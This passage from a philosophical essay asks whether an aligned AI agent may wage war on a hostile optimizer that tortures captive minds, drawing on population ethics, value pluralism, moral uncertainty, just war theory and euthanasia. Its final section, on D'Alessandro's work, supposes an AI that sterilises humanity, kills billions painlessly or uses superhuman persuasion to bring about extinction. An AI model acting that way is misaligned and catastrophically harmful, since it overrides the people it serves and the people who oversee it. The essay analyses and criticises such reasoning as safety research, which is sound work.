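Frick thinks we can have a reason to create the better-off of two possible people even if we have no reason to create either. Pummer thinks that worse later lives count against the war if they would contain more suffering, but he accepts that they don't if they would contain less joy and no suffering. For lives that contain some suffering, as nearly all real lives do, he adds a principle meant to show that choosing the less happy ones can still be wrong.

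### Counting happy lives for less

McMahan now rejects the claim that we have no reason to create happy people. He thinks we have a reason but that it is weaker than the corresponding reason not to create miserable ones. McMahan ranks four reasons concerning goods and evils of equal size, from strongest to weakest:

1. The reason not to harm someone who exists anyway.
2. The reason not to create someone whose life contains the same harm.
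3. The reason to benefit someone who exists anyway.
4. The reason to create someone whose life contains the same benefit.

On McMahan's view, a benefit matters more if someone would be worse off without it, and nobody is worse off for never having been created. But suffering is terrible for whoever undergoes it, even if they would otherwise never have existed. He therefore thinks the reason not to create someone who will suffer is almost as strong as the reason not to inflict that suffering on an existing person.

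He does not put numbers on these reasons, but the example shows what a discount would do. Suppose that we multiply the happiness of uncreated lives by some fraction and count everything else in full:

| Weight on uncreated happy lives | Loss from destruction | Misery averted | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 100,000 | Destruction |
| 0.1 | 53,000 | 100,000 | Destruction |
| 0.2 | 103,000 | 100,000 | Coexistence |
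| 0.5 | 253,000 | 100,000 | Coexistence |
| 1 | 503,000 | 100,000 | Coexistence |

The verdict changes at a weight of 0.194. Doubling the weight given to harm to existing beings lowers that threshold only to 0.188, because there are so few of them.

The calculation discounts each happy life as a whole, but McMahan compares the goods and evils within lives. Suppose each life, valued at +50, contains 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If we discount only the happiness, coexistence is better only when the weight on happiness exceeds about 0.33. Someone who thinks uncreated happiness counts for a quarter as much as suffering would therefore choose destruction, although they would choose coexistence if they discounted whole lives.

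Discounting only happiness also has an ugly implication, which McMahan acknowledges. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and uncreated happiness counts for half. The life is worth living, but its discounted value is 30 − 50 = −20. Six such lives total −120, so creating six people with lives worth living would be worse than creating one person whose life contained 100 units of suffering and no happiness. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result a "Sadistic Conclusion". McMahan thinks one can argue that his view doesn't entail it, but still counts it among the view's "serious problems".

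Earl raises two further objections to giving happy lives any weight. If they had weight, people would sometimes have a duty to have children, and would sometimes have to create a new happy person instead of preventing the suffering of an existing one. The second implication is hard to accept when a single captive could be freed. But giving happy lives no weight also has a drawback. If destruction and coexistence were otherwise equally good, an agent that accepted the full asymmetry would have no reason to care whether ten billion happy lives ever began.

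If the future is large enough, whether uncreated happiness gets any weight may matter more than how much it gets. If it counts at 1 percent of full weight, 10,000 happy lives are not enough to favour coexistence in the example, but 194,000 would balance the attack's other effects, and any more would favour coexistence. A civilisation of a trillion people could easily have that many descendants.

### Does the full asymmetry make extinction too easy to justify?

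If future happiness counts for nothing while future misery counts in full, the unborn population of even a flourishing civilisation can only count against its survival. Suppose a civilisation has a trillion people in each generation, and one in every million people born has a life at −100 while the rest are happy. Each new generation would contain a million miserable lives, or 100 million units of misery. If the civilisation would otherwise last a million more generations, that adds up to 10¹⁴ units of misery, and on the full asymmetry no happiness offsets it. An agent that ranked outcomes this way would make everyone infertile even if there were no hostile optimizer, and even if infertility cost each living person almost 100 units, nearly twice the value of a whole life at +50.

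Roberts describes a similar argument that McMahan makes against the asymmetry. In it, we could populate a distant planet with a very large number of people. Most would have lives well worth living, but it is statistically certain that a much smaller number would have bad lives. If only the bad lives count, populating the planet would be wrong, but McMahan thinks it is permissible and even required.

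Roberts agrees that populating the planet is permissible, but thinks this is compatible with the asymmetry. Before anyone exists, each possible person has a very good chance of a happy life and a small chance of a miserable one. A parent may take such a gamble for their own child. Each person's own prospects therefore make it permissible to populate the planet, without using one person's happiness to make up for another's misery.

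This reply works better for the descendants of the trillion than for the optimizer's captives. Each descendant has excellent prospects, while a mind the optimizer creates to be tortured has almost no prospect of a good life. The agent can therefore accept the reply, let its own civilisation have children, and still have a strong reason to stop the optimizer. But Roberts ranks the populated world below the empty one if some of its people turn out miserable. An agent programmed always to bring about the better outcome would therefore prefer the empty world despite her defence.

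Defenders of the asymmetry can also oppose extinction for reasons other than the happiness of possible people. Pummer accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that it comes from that happiness. Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with concern for humanity's long-term survival. But these other reasons must outweigh the misery that a long future would contain.

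McMahan's weaker view gives future happiness some weight of its own, but in a passage Roberts quotes, he sees a dilemma in deciding how much. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction will also be weaker than many of us believe. If the reason to create a happy person is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

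Part of the answer may be that the two decisions involve very different numbers of people. A couple's own plans could easily outweigh a weak reason to create one child, while the same reason multiplied by trillions of future people could be a powerful objection to extinction. But Roberts worries that this kind of multiplication could also justify drastically reducing the wellbeing of everyone alive for a tiny chance that humanity will survive forever, a danger that the asymmetry avoids. An agent that reasoned this way might leave the optimizer's existing captives in agony whenever freeing them slightly increased the risk to a large enough happy future.

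## What else of value would destruction remove?

So far the case against an attack has rested mainly on the present and future happiness it would destroy. But if someone replaced the trillion people with equally happy strangers, as in the replacement argument, every friendship and unfinished piece of research would end. Many people would feel that something had been lost, even apart from the killing being wrong.

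Value pluralism can explain that reaction. It is the view that several things matter in themselves, and that we cannot reduce them all to one, such as the absence of suffering. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known defender, thought that these values often conflict and that no society could fully realise all of them. Pluralists disagree about what belongs on the list, but the usual candidates include these:

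- Knowledge: archives might survive a war, but records that nobody understands are worth much less than a living science.
- Relationships: the love between two particular people ends when they die, and a new couple elsewhere doesn't replace it.
- Self-government: a civilisation can lose this without a single death, for instance if its AI starts a war on its behalf without asking.
- Culture: a language or a musical tradition needs people who keep it up.
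- Variety of life: losing the last members of a species seems worse than losing the same number of individuals from a common one.
- Shared projects: people devote their lives to work that they expect others to continue.

Some of these goods don't shrink in proportion to the population. Suppose the trillion people's happiness is worth 100 units and their knowledge and culture another 60, and that the knowledge and culture survive as long as a tenth of the people do. An attack that killed half of the people would destroy 50 units of value, while one that killed everyone would destroy 160. For this pluralist, killing everyone is therefore more than three times as bad as killing half, whereas it would be twice as bad if only happiness counted.

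Even someone who accepts the full procreation asymmetry can think it bad if a civilisation's science and art stop for ever.

But some of these goods count in favor of attacking, because the captives have no say in how they live and no chance to learn or build anything. If the optimizer offered to keep them permanently sedated, a strong negative utilitarian would have no further objection on their behalf, but a pluralist would still object that they lacked these goods.

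### Outweighing, incomparability and limits

The simplest pluralist claim is that these other goods can outweigh some suffering. In the earlier example, destruction gave up 80 units of good to remove 9 units of suffering, so destruction was better when k, the weight on suffering, exceeded about 8.9. If those 80 units were all happiness, and destruction would also remove 50 units of knowledge, culture and other such goods, k would have to exceed 130/9, or about 14.4. An agent with a k of 10 would then switch from destruction to coexistence. If both outcomes contained ten times as much suffering, however, k would only have to exceed about 1.4, so a pluralist who gave suffering just twice the weight of good would choose destruction.

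Other pluralists doubt that anyone could put a figure like 50 on a culture. They argue that we cannot compare such goods precisely with suffering. Suppose an agent has thought hard and cannot say that either destruction or coexistence is better. If the two were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one, such as sparing one more captive a moment of pain, would make it better. It is hard to believe that so small a change would settle the matter, so the options are probably not equal, and neither is better.

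This sounds as if it would paralyse the agent, but it does so only within a certain range. Suppose k is 15, and any value between 25 and 150 would be reasonable for the other goods that destruction removes:

| Suffering removed | Weight of that suffering | Total good lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 units | 13.5 | 105 to 230 | Coexistence |
| 9 units | 135 | 105 to 230 | Neither is better |
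| 90 units | 1,350 | 105 to 230 | Destruction |

In the middle row, the agent may presumably choose either option, but it should avoid wavering between them. If it spent a century's resources preparing for war and then decided to coexist, it would have done worse than if it had chosen coexistence at the start, even though each decision was permissible when made. Containment would only postpone the choice while the captives continued to suffer.

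A third group of pluralists claims that no single value should always override the others. They therefore reject strong negative utilitarianism and lexical threshold views, both of which let suffering override everything else. Their position seems to rule out an attack that would kill everyone on both sides, but allow a less destructive one.

The pluralist's principle that no value has unlimited priority also applies to the goods the pluralist wants to protect. Someone who would refuse the total attack however many captives there were, and however badly they suffered, would be giving the survival of civilisation unlimited priority. A consistent pluralist must either admit that enough suffering could justify the loss of everything else, or say that the objection to attacking comes from what an agent may do to people, not from how much their lives and culture are worth.

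So a pluralist can favour destruction, and in an extreme case probably should, unless some right forbids it. Pluralism raises the amount of suffering needed to justify an attack, and makes an attack that leaves survivors much easier to defend than one that leaves none.

### When does tolerance end?

Pluralists usually also care about letting others live by different values. In an essay on how to treat agents whose values differ from ours, Joe Carlsmith imagines people who are kind and law-abiding but want to spend nearly all their resources making paperclips. Other people may find this wasteful, but a liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors, because what they do with their own property is their business.

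Carlsmith contrasts this attitude with that of a pure maximizer, which sees everyone else's body and property as material for something better. Total utilitarianism has the same problem in theory, as the replacement argument showed. Carlsmith thinks a good agent should give some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and respect boundaries around what is theirs.

These boundaries do not protect torture. Parents are not allowed to abuse their children in the privacy of their home, and some abuses inside a country can justify crossing its border. Carlsmith expects similar conflicts once people can create suffering digital minds on personal computers. He observes that in such cases we usually cross one boundary to stop the violation of another.

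An attack on the hostile optimizer therefore needs a better justification than a difference in values. If the optimizer filled its region with paperclips and harmed nobody, the agent should mostly leave it alone. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he regards competing for unclaimed galaxies as very different from aggression against someone who already lives there. So an agent could race a peaceful paperclip maker to empty stars, but that wouldn't entitle it to bomb the paperclip maker's factories. If the optimizer holds captives in agony, however, it loses its claim to be left alone.

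This is a more plausible account of why intervention is permissible than adding up values, because it doesn't imply that we may invade anyone who uses resources badly. It gives much less guidance on how much damage is permissible when intervening, since being allowed to break down a door to rescue a child doesn't mean being allowed to blow up the street.

### Would anything be lost with the optimizer itself?

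The optimizer might be conscious, and it might have discovered or made things of value. Effective altruists have debated whether AIs that don't share human values would have moral value, and some total utilitarians think they could have as much as humans do. These utilitarians care whether a being has good experiences or gets what it wants. A conscious AI could enjoy making paperclips, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch.

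Supporters of this view add that consciousness may not be rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses. An AI trained largely on human writing might also absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

The opposing argument is that the ability to reach goals may be separate from joy, curiosity or consciousness. A powerful optimizer might then be a single unconscious process, with nothing resembling a civilisation. Even if it employed conscious workers, their experiences might be mostly bad. Both sides are guessing about systems nobody has built, and the agent would have to examine the particular optimizer it faced.

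For a traditional utilitarian, any satisfaction the optimizer gets counts in favour of coexistence. If the original example had left out 10 units of it, the critical k would rise from about 8.9 to 10. That difference is small, but if the optimizer could enjoy itself more than all its captives could suffer, a traditional utilitarian would have to coexist even with a sadist. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because of sadists. Most pluralists would say that pleasure in someone else's agony has no value, or makes things worse.

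Carlsmith is open to respecting sophisticated agents even if they are not conscious. He argues that our concept of consciousness is poorly understood, and that aliens with a slightly different concept might decide that humans lack what the aliens care about. This could be a reason not to delete a harmless machine, but it gives little reason to spare the hostile optimizer, since he explicitly excludes sadists with torture chambers and owners of suffering slaves from the tolerance he recommends.

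The optimizer's achievements are easier to separate from the suffering it causes. A mathematical proof is still true even if a torturer found it. If the agent could copy the optimizer's scientific records before an attack, or disable the optimizer without erasing them, it would have a reason to do so despite some drawbacks. One drawback would be delay, and it would be hard to explain to the captives that their rescue had to wait until the records were safe.

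### "Three Worlds Collide"

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct, and it sets several of these values against one another. It begins with aliens who eat their children, whom the human crew call Babyeaters. According to *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, they also have honour, friendship and art, and have fought no wars since they finished adopting the scientific method. The crew reject both exterminating them and leaving the children to die, and look for a way to save the children that preserves the culture.

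Then a third ship arrives, carrying the Superhappies, who have abolished pain among themselves and feel the suffering of others as their own. Most of the crew are incapacitated with distress when they learn about the Babyeaters. The Superhappies are far more advanced than humans and think perhaps fifteen to thirty times as fast.

The Superhappies intend to stop the Babyeaters, but human life horrifies them too, because humans still permit bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The captain, Akon, protests that humans chose this. Their negotiator answers that human children didn't, and that a child in pain doesn't reflect on its meaning but only calls for it to stop.

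They propose that each species change its values partway towards the others':

- The Babyeaters will eat their young only before the young become conscious.
- Humans and Babyeaters will give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies will learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour.
- Humans and Superhappies will produce extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious, as compensation to the Babyeaters.

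The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and prepare to impose the changes on the whole species. The Babyeaters cannot resist, and humans can only because the human crew has discovered how to make a star explode, which closes the passages through space that lead to it.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", Akon accepts the bargain and humanity waits to be changed. Many people kill themselves first, including a quarter of the ship's crew, and some parents also kill their children. In the "True Ending", a crew member stuns Akon to stop him from keeping his word. The crew return to Huygens, a colony of fifteen billion people, and blow up its sun to cut the Superhappies off from Earth. They give the colony less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally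 be unhappy!" The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters, so they will presumably save the alien children.

The Superhappies use force to end suffering, and the humans use it to kill most of a planet's population so that the rest of humanity can go on suffering a little. An aligned agent that attacks a torturer may see itself as the rescuer in this story, but a slightly different agent with the same confidence would invade a society whose worst problem was heartbreak. The human crew are defending a rich mixture of values, yet they put no limit on one of them, humanity's right to remain itself, which they treat as something that fifteen billion lives cannot outweigh.

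The two uses of force against suffering are not equivalent, though. The Babyeaters' children die in agony and beg for it to stop, while most adult humans in the story endorse their lives, pain included. The negotiator's point about human children is good, but it supports better anaesthetics much more clearly than it supports rewriting everyone's mind.

Readers disagreed about which ending was better. Yudkowsky had told them that the second would become the "True Ending" only if someone proposed its solution in the comments in time, and someone did. Yet *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a wiki essay on All The Tropes, describes preferring the "Normal Ending" as one of the most common reactions. It attributes this to the Superhappies having friends, creating things and exploring rather than idly seeking pleasure, so a merged humanity would keep much of what people fear losing in a life of permanent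 bliss. A pluralist would count self-government and a distinctively human way of life as the main losses.

Commenters on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), a post by the novelist Peter Watts, were similarly split. One thought the Babyeaters were simply wrong, because a fair judge would have to imagine the children's deaths as well as the survivors' lives, but also thought the Superhappies overreacted to mild suffering. Another doubted that humans could understand crystalline aliens well enough to justify interfering at all. A third complained that the bargain was lopsided, because humans would have to eat infants in exchange for jokes and art. Nobody appears to have polled readers, and people who comment on such stories are not a random sample, so these reactions show only that thoughtful people can disagree about the case.

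### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

The aligned agent may itself be unsure which side of this disagreement is right. Even if it knew every fact about the war, it might not know how much weight to give suffering, or whether culture matters at all apart from the people who enjoy it.

One approach is to maximise expected value across moral theories. The agent multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, then adds the results. Suppose it gives a 50 percent probability to a k of 1, 30 percent to a k of 15 and 20 percent to a k of 25. In the original example, with no pluralist goods added, destruction is 71 units worse than coexistence on the first theory, 55 better on the second and 145 better on the third. The expected difference is −35.5 + 16.5 + 29 = 10, so the agent should attack.

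This result depends on treating a unit of happiness as equally important on all three theories, so that a higher k means suffering matters more. One could instead hold the importance of suffering fixed, so that a higher k means happiness matters less. The advantage of destruction then shrinks from 55 to about 3.7 on the second theory and from 145 to 5.8 on the third. The expected difference becomes about −33, and the agent should coexist, even though the probabilities and each theory's ranking of the two options are unchanged. The theories themselves don't determine which scale is correct.

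Theories with unlimited stakes cause a worse problem. If each life of torture is infinitely bad on a lexical threshold view, then even a one-in-a-billion chance that the view is true makes the expected badness infinite. The agent would then decide whether to go to war based on the least plausible theory it takes seriously. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad on a rival theory, the calculation gives no answer, because subtracting one infinity from another is undefined.

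Finite theories can dominate in a similar way. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes bounded from unbounded views of the future's value. On an unbounded view, a large enough civilisation can be worth any finite amount, so that view can outweigh every bounded one as the possible future grows. The agent could prevent this by rescaling the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. With only two options, however, this amounts to a vote weighted by probability, in which a theory on which coexistence is slightly better counts as much as an equally probable one on which it is monstrous.

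Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea of a moral parliament, which replaces the sum with a negotiation. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and trade votes. A single agent imagines this bargaining as part of its own reasoning, whereas the Superhappies' plan is a similar bargain between species.

Suppose pluralists who favour coexistence hold 60 of 100 seats, supporters of a high k hold 30, and defenders of a lexical threshold hold 10. The last group gets no extra seats for calling the captives' agony infinitely bad, but its delegates care so much about reducing it that they will trade their votes on almost everything else to do so. The pluralists might agree to contain the optimizer and spend a tenth of the civilisation's wealth on a settlement, in return for a promise not to attack. Every group could prefer this to risking defeat.

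The parliament works less well if the only options are to attack or do nothing and the delegates have no other issues on which to trade votes. The attack then loses by 60 votes to 40, even if the majority only slightly prefers to do nothing. One remedy is to have the delegates negotiate as though a lottery weighted by votes would decide the outcome, so that the minority always has something to bargain with.

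For a decision this irreversible, the parliament seems the safer method, because an improbable theory cannot lead to war just because the stakes would be high if it were true. But the parliament may respond too weakly if such a theory is true. It also assumes that every delegate has something to trade, and some may not. A delegate who believes that killing innocent people is forbidden, whatever the benefit, would not trade that vote for a better outcome.

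## May the agent kill captives or bystanders to end the suffering?

A rule against killing concerns what the agent may do to people, not which outcome is best, and how it applies depends on who would die. An attacker can lose the right not to be killed by posing a wrongful threat, which philosophers call liability. A person can also waive the right by consenting. If someone has neither lost nor waived the right, killing them may still be the lesser evil. Lazar (2016), in *Notes to War*, says that in such cases the victims' rights are overridden but not lost, so they still have a legitimate complaint.

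| Who the attack kills or destroys | Most promising justification | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer alone | Liability | The agent may be wrong that nobody else is inside |
| The captives | Consent | Some may want to live |
| Bystanders in the optimizer's domain | Lesser evil | They gain nothing from the attack |
| The agent's own people | Consent or lesser evil | Nobody can consent for everybody |

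### An optimizer with nobody inside

Suppose the captives run on separate hardware, and the agent can disable the optimizer without touching them. McMahan (2014) argues in *Proportionality and Just Cause* that there is a just cause for war only if those one must attack are potentially liable to attack. An optimizer that tortures minds and refuses to stop meets this condition if it is morally responsible for anything. If it is an unconscious process, it probably has no right that an attack could violate. If it is conscious but can't help what it does, that is a reason to switch it off instead of erasing it, if both are equally safe, but not a reason to let it continue.

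The agent may not know whether the hardware is empty. One common proposal permits an act if the probability that it breaks a moral rule is below some threshold. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney criticises this proposal as seemingly arbitrary. Repeated acts are also a problem for it. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and the agent wants to destroy 100 facilities, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing minds. Every strike passes the test, yet the chance that at least one kills somebody is about 63 percent. The agent should therefore judge the campaign as a whole, and also consider how many minds each facility might hold.

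### Killing the captives

If the agent can reach the optimizer only by erasing the captives, the closest human precedent is euthanasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia* lists five conditions that advocates of the practice usually require. The person must be terminally ill; be unlikely to benefit from a cure; be suffering intolerably or have an unacceptably burdensome life; have an enduring, voluntary and competent wish to die; and be unable to end their life without help.

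The captives are suffering intolerably and are presumably helpless. They aren't terminally ill, which strengthens the case for killing them, because a dying patient's pain will soon end and theirs might last for millions of years. But if the agent has a good chance of freeing them next year, killing them now is like killing a patient whose treatment is on its way.

The wish to die is harder to establish. By Leighton's definition, anyone in extreme suffering would prefer to die at that moment, so almost every captive would qualify if a momentary preference were enough. But advocates of euthanasia require an enduring wish, formed with time for reflection, and a captive in constant agony has no such time. A mind created to be tortured also never had the chance to state its wishes in advance, as patients can.

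Some captives may want to live despite their suffering. Singer (2010), in *Not Justifying Involuntary Euthanasia*, a passage from *Practical Ethics*, argues that a person's wish to go on living is good evidence that their life is worth living. Singer sees some plausibility in killing a person against their wishes, for their own good, only when they don't realise what agony is coming, such as someone who has unknowingly fallen into the hands of sadists who will torture her to death. Singer thinks such cases are found mostly in fiction and would treat the rule against involuntary euthanasia as absolute in practice.

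Singer's exception resembles the agent's case but doesn't cover captives who still want to live. They already know what the torture is like, so they aren't making the mistake that would excuse killing them. However, the optimizer may have designed its captives to want to live, perhaps to discourage a rescuer from erasing them. Their wishes would then be weaker evidence about their welfare, but it doesn't follow that the agent may ignore them, since people don't choose their own survival instinct either.

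The philosopher J. David Velleman rejects even voluntary euthanasia in most cases. He argues that a person's wellbeing matters only because the person has value, so nobody may destroy the person for the sake of their wellbeing. He makes an exception for a life so degraded that the person's rational nature is in doubt. Permanent excruciating pain might qualify, since people in such pain cannot attend to anything else. As the encyclopedia points out, his position seems to conflict with the accepted right to refuse life-prolonging treatment.

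Soldiers have sometimes killed the wounded without asking them. *Battlefield euthanasia* recounts how the surgeon Ambroise Paré, in 1537, saw a French soldier cut the throats of mortally wounded enemies. The soldier told the horrified Paré that he would want the same if he were in their condition. In 2010, a Canadian court martial convicted Captain Robert Semrau of disgraceful conduct for shooting a wounded Taliban fighter. *Is Battlefield Mercy Killing Morally Justifiable?* (Bradley, 2021) applies three frameworks from Canadian military ethics training and concludes that such killings are wrong. The French soldier's reasoning is especially risky for an AI, because what the AI would want in the captives' place may be very different from what they want.

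The agent might have options that a battlefield medic lacks if the captives are digital minds. If it can pause their programs, it can end their suffering without killing anyone. It could later restart a few under painless conditions and ask what they want. But a pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from death, so the agent would have to protect the stored programs and keep looking for somewhere safe to run them.

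If the optimizer has backups, erasing the running minds may achieve nothing, because it can restart them. If the agent erases a captive and runs a copy made before the torture, some philosophers would say that the captive survives as that copy and loses only the memories since. Others would say that the agent has killed one person and revived a different one. If the agent is unsure which view is right, it should prefer rescuing the suffering mind to replacing it with the copy.

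The captives may also disagree about whether they want to die. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, Bowen considers a requirement that defenders obtain the consent of the people they defend, except those who can neither consent nor refuse. Several philosophers, including McMahan and Helen Frowe, doubt that refusals matter when a threatened group isn't unanimous. Their doubt is reasonable for a rescue, since otherwise one captive's refusal could leave a trillion others to be tortured. It is much less convincing when the agent plans to kill everybody. If 90 percent ask for death and 10 percent ask to live, the majority can consent only for themselves, and the agent would need a lesser-evil justification for killing the rest.

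### Bystanders in the optimizer's domain

The optimizer's region might also contain contented minds who have no part in the torture and have less to gain from a rescue than the captives do. Eggert distinguishes such bystanders from beneficiaries, the people a humanitarian war is meant to protect from their own government. *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* questions how far an expected benefit can justify harm, especially when the beneficiaries are a group. If a rescue gives each captive a 70 percent chance of freedom and a 30 percent chance of death, every captive could welcome the gamble. But if everyone in one facility is certain to die so that the others can go free, those who die gain nothing from the benefit to the group.

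Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that, in traditional just war theory, a war must have a reasonable hope of success, be a last resort, and not cause destruction out of proportion to its benefits. Acts within the war must also be proportionate and must not cause unnecessary harm.

Suppose one plan of attack would free a million captives and kill 200,000 bystanders, while another would free 950,000 and kill 10,000. The first plan kills 190,000 more people to free 50,000 more captives, so the necessity test counts heavily against it, even though freeing five captives for each death may sound proportionate. Now suppose that an agreement with the optimizer could free 940,000 captives without killing anyone. The second attack would free only 10,000 more captives than the agreement, and it would kill 10,000 bystanders.

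It also matters whether the agent intends the deaths. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) describes Michael Walzer's view that soldiers may target only combatants, and that any unintended harm to others must be proportionate to the military objective. One test of intention is whether the plan would still work if the victims somehow survived. A plan to bomb a power station would still work if the people nearby survived, but a plan to kill contented residents until the optimizer surrendered would not, so those deaths would be intended.

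Erasing the captives to end their pain is intentional killing by this test, because the plan fails if they survive in agony. The agent can't excuse it as collateral damage. If captives die because their hardware fails during a rescue, their deaths are unintended, since the agent is trying to save them.

McMahan and other revisionists challenge Walzer's defence of these rules. They argue that liability depends on what each individual has done, so a civilian who willingly maintains the torture programs may be a legitimate target, while a mind that the optimizer forces to fight may not be. Their view seems right in principle, but the agent would rarely know enough about individuals to apply it.

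### The agent's own people

The agent can't authorise an attack that would kill some of its own people by itself, because its job is to protect them. Sending volunteers is easiest to defend, since they can accept the danger for themselves. A vote is harder to defend because it also puts people who opposed the war at risk. If 70 percent of the trillion people vote for a war that gives everyone a 10 percent risk of death, the expected deaths include about 30 billion people who voted against it.

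A vote to share the risk equally is still much fairer than a vote to sacrifice one small star system, because most voters in the second case risk nothing themselves. Even unanimous support among adults wouldn't settle the matter for children. The bystanders who would die have not harmed the captives and will not benefit from the attack, so a majority can't make their deaths permissible just by preferring the result.

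Bystanders may still owe the captives something. Tesón, a defender of humanitarian intervention, argues that we have an obligation to rescue victims of tyranny if we can do so with a reasonable sacrifice. Higher taxes or smaller homes would be reasonable if they could free a trillion minds. Usually no one can demand that a bystander die, although some philosophers think people are not free to refuse a sacrifice when the consequences of refusing are bad enough.

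### When nobody survives

On most views, killing a trillion people is wrong because of what it does to each of them. Philosophers disagree about whether causing their extinction is a further wrong. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) discusses the question within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Individuals can object to a principle only for reasons of their own, so the abstract value of a culture or a large population is not enough to reject one.

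Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues within this framework that extinction is wrong because it harms people who already exist, for example through early death, and agrees with some defenders of the procreation asymmetry that people who are never born have no complaint. Frick argues that extinction is also wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole, even if everyone died out willingly. Beard and Kaczmarek broadly accept both reasons but argue that possible people could have claims too. They draw on Parfit's view that existence can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than never existing. If they are right, a war of total destruction also wrongs the descendants it prevents from being born.

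Contractualism may protect the trillion less than it first appears to. If we compare complaints one at a time, a captive facing endless agony has a stronger complaint than a citizen facing painless death. But a principle that permits killing uninvolved people whenever someone else is worse off would leave everyone insecure, so the citizen has good reason to reject it, even before knowing whether this war will happen.

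### Can suffering pass the threshold?

Deontological theories hold that duties can forbid an act even if it would have the best results. Absolutist versions hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* associates this position with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". An absolutist would let the agent disable an empty optimizer, but not intentionally kill innocent people to free any number of captives.

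Many deontologists find this too rigid and hold that the duty applies only until the stakes reach some threshold, beyond which whether an act is right depends on its consequences. For example, torturing one innocent person might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand.

If the threshold is a fixed level of disaster, any s-risk will almost certainly exceed it. The agent would then be back to weighing suffering against good, and the duty would give the trillion people no protection exactly when they needed it. A sliding scale, on which worse wrongs require greater disasters, does more. Suppose the agent may kill one innocent person only if this frees at least 1,000 captives from a life of agony:

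| Innocent people killed | Captives the attack must free |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 100 billion (a tenth of the agent's people) | 100 trillion |
| 1 trillion (all of them) | 1 quadrillion |

Stopping an optimizer with a trillion captives would not meet the threshold for killing a tenth of the civilisation, but stopping one with Vinding's 10²⁴ victims would justify killing all of it. If enough deaths can meet the threshold, it is hard to see why extreme suffering shouldn't. Defenders of a threshold could avoid this conclusion only by making the required ratio rise without limit, which would bring them close to absolutism.

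Nobody has a convincing way to choose the ratio, though, or to show why it should be 1,000 captives for each death and not 900 or 2,000. Larry Alexander points out that when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to pull another person into danger so that killing becomes permissible. The agent would be similarly tempted to wait while the optimizer created a few more captives. A sensible rule would exclude victims whom the agent allowed into danger for this purpose, but the position of the threshold would still be unexplained.

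### Could duties make the agent more dangerous?

One might expect an agent with strong duties against harm to be safer than one that simply maximises good results. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that it may not be. His main target is moderate deontology, on which the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. He shows how this could lead an AI to oppose all procreation:

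1. Creating a person causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of being created are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So creating people is wrong.

An AI that accepted this conclusion might only refuse to help people have children. Most deontologists treat duties as agent-relative, meaning that each agent must avoid doing wrong but need not minimise everyone's wrongdoing. However, the AI may expect people to use it to create 10²³ or more new beings. If it must minimise its own wrongs over time, it could judge that killing ten billion people painlessly now is the smaller wrong. D'Alessandro cites several philosophers who think we must sometimes violate a few rights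 to avoid violating more later.

If the AI may never do wrong now to prevent its own later wrongs, then preventing those wrongs gives it no reason to kill. But it might still sterilise people, if it classed that as permissible, or use superhuman persuasion to convince them to die out.

Rights-based and contractualist theories can lead to the same conclusion, because nobody consents to being born into a life that involves harm. D'Alessandro also criticises non-aggregative deontology, which denies that many deaths are worse than one. Some of its defenders would use a weighted lottery to choose which group to save. If the choice were between extinction and losing half the population, the lottery would pick extinction one time in three.

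Adding an absolute ban on killing isn't a simple remedy. Almost every act has some chance of causing death, so a ban on all such risks would stop the agent from doing anything. A ban only on acts above some level of risk would forbid both options if the agent had to either kill a thousand people or cause extinction, so it couldn't help the agent choose between them.

The argument succeeds against theories that apply a strong harm-benefit asymmetry to creating people, and against those on which the number of people affected doesn't matter. It is weaker against a duty that concerns only what the agent does now and doesn't treat creating a person who will probably be happy as an injury. D'Alessandro allows that libertarian deontology, which forbids using people without their consent, may avoid some of the problems, since creating someone isn't obviously using them. But libertarian deontology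 has its own dangers, such as protecting a hobbyist who builds deadly viruses in a garage.

An aligned agent that reasons deontologically is not necessarily cautious. It might make two errors at once, leaving the optimizer alone because the torture is somebody else's wrong, and sterilising its own people because it would share responsibility for their children.

### Leaving victims to their fate

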